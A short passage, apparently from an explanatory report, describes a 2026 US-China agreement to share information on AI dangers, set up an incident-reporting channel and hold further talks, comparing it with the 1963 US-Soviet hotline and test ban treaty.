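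Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, set up a channel for reporting incidents, and hold further talks. The title of Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) uses the American name for these talks, while China's statement called them simply an AI dialogue. Neither side promised to slow its AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, but they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958.
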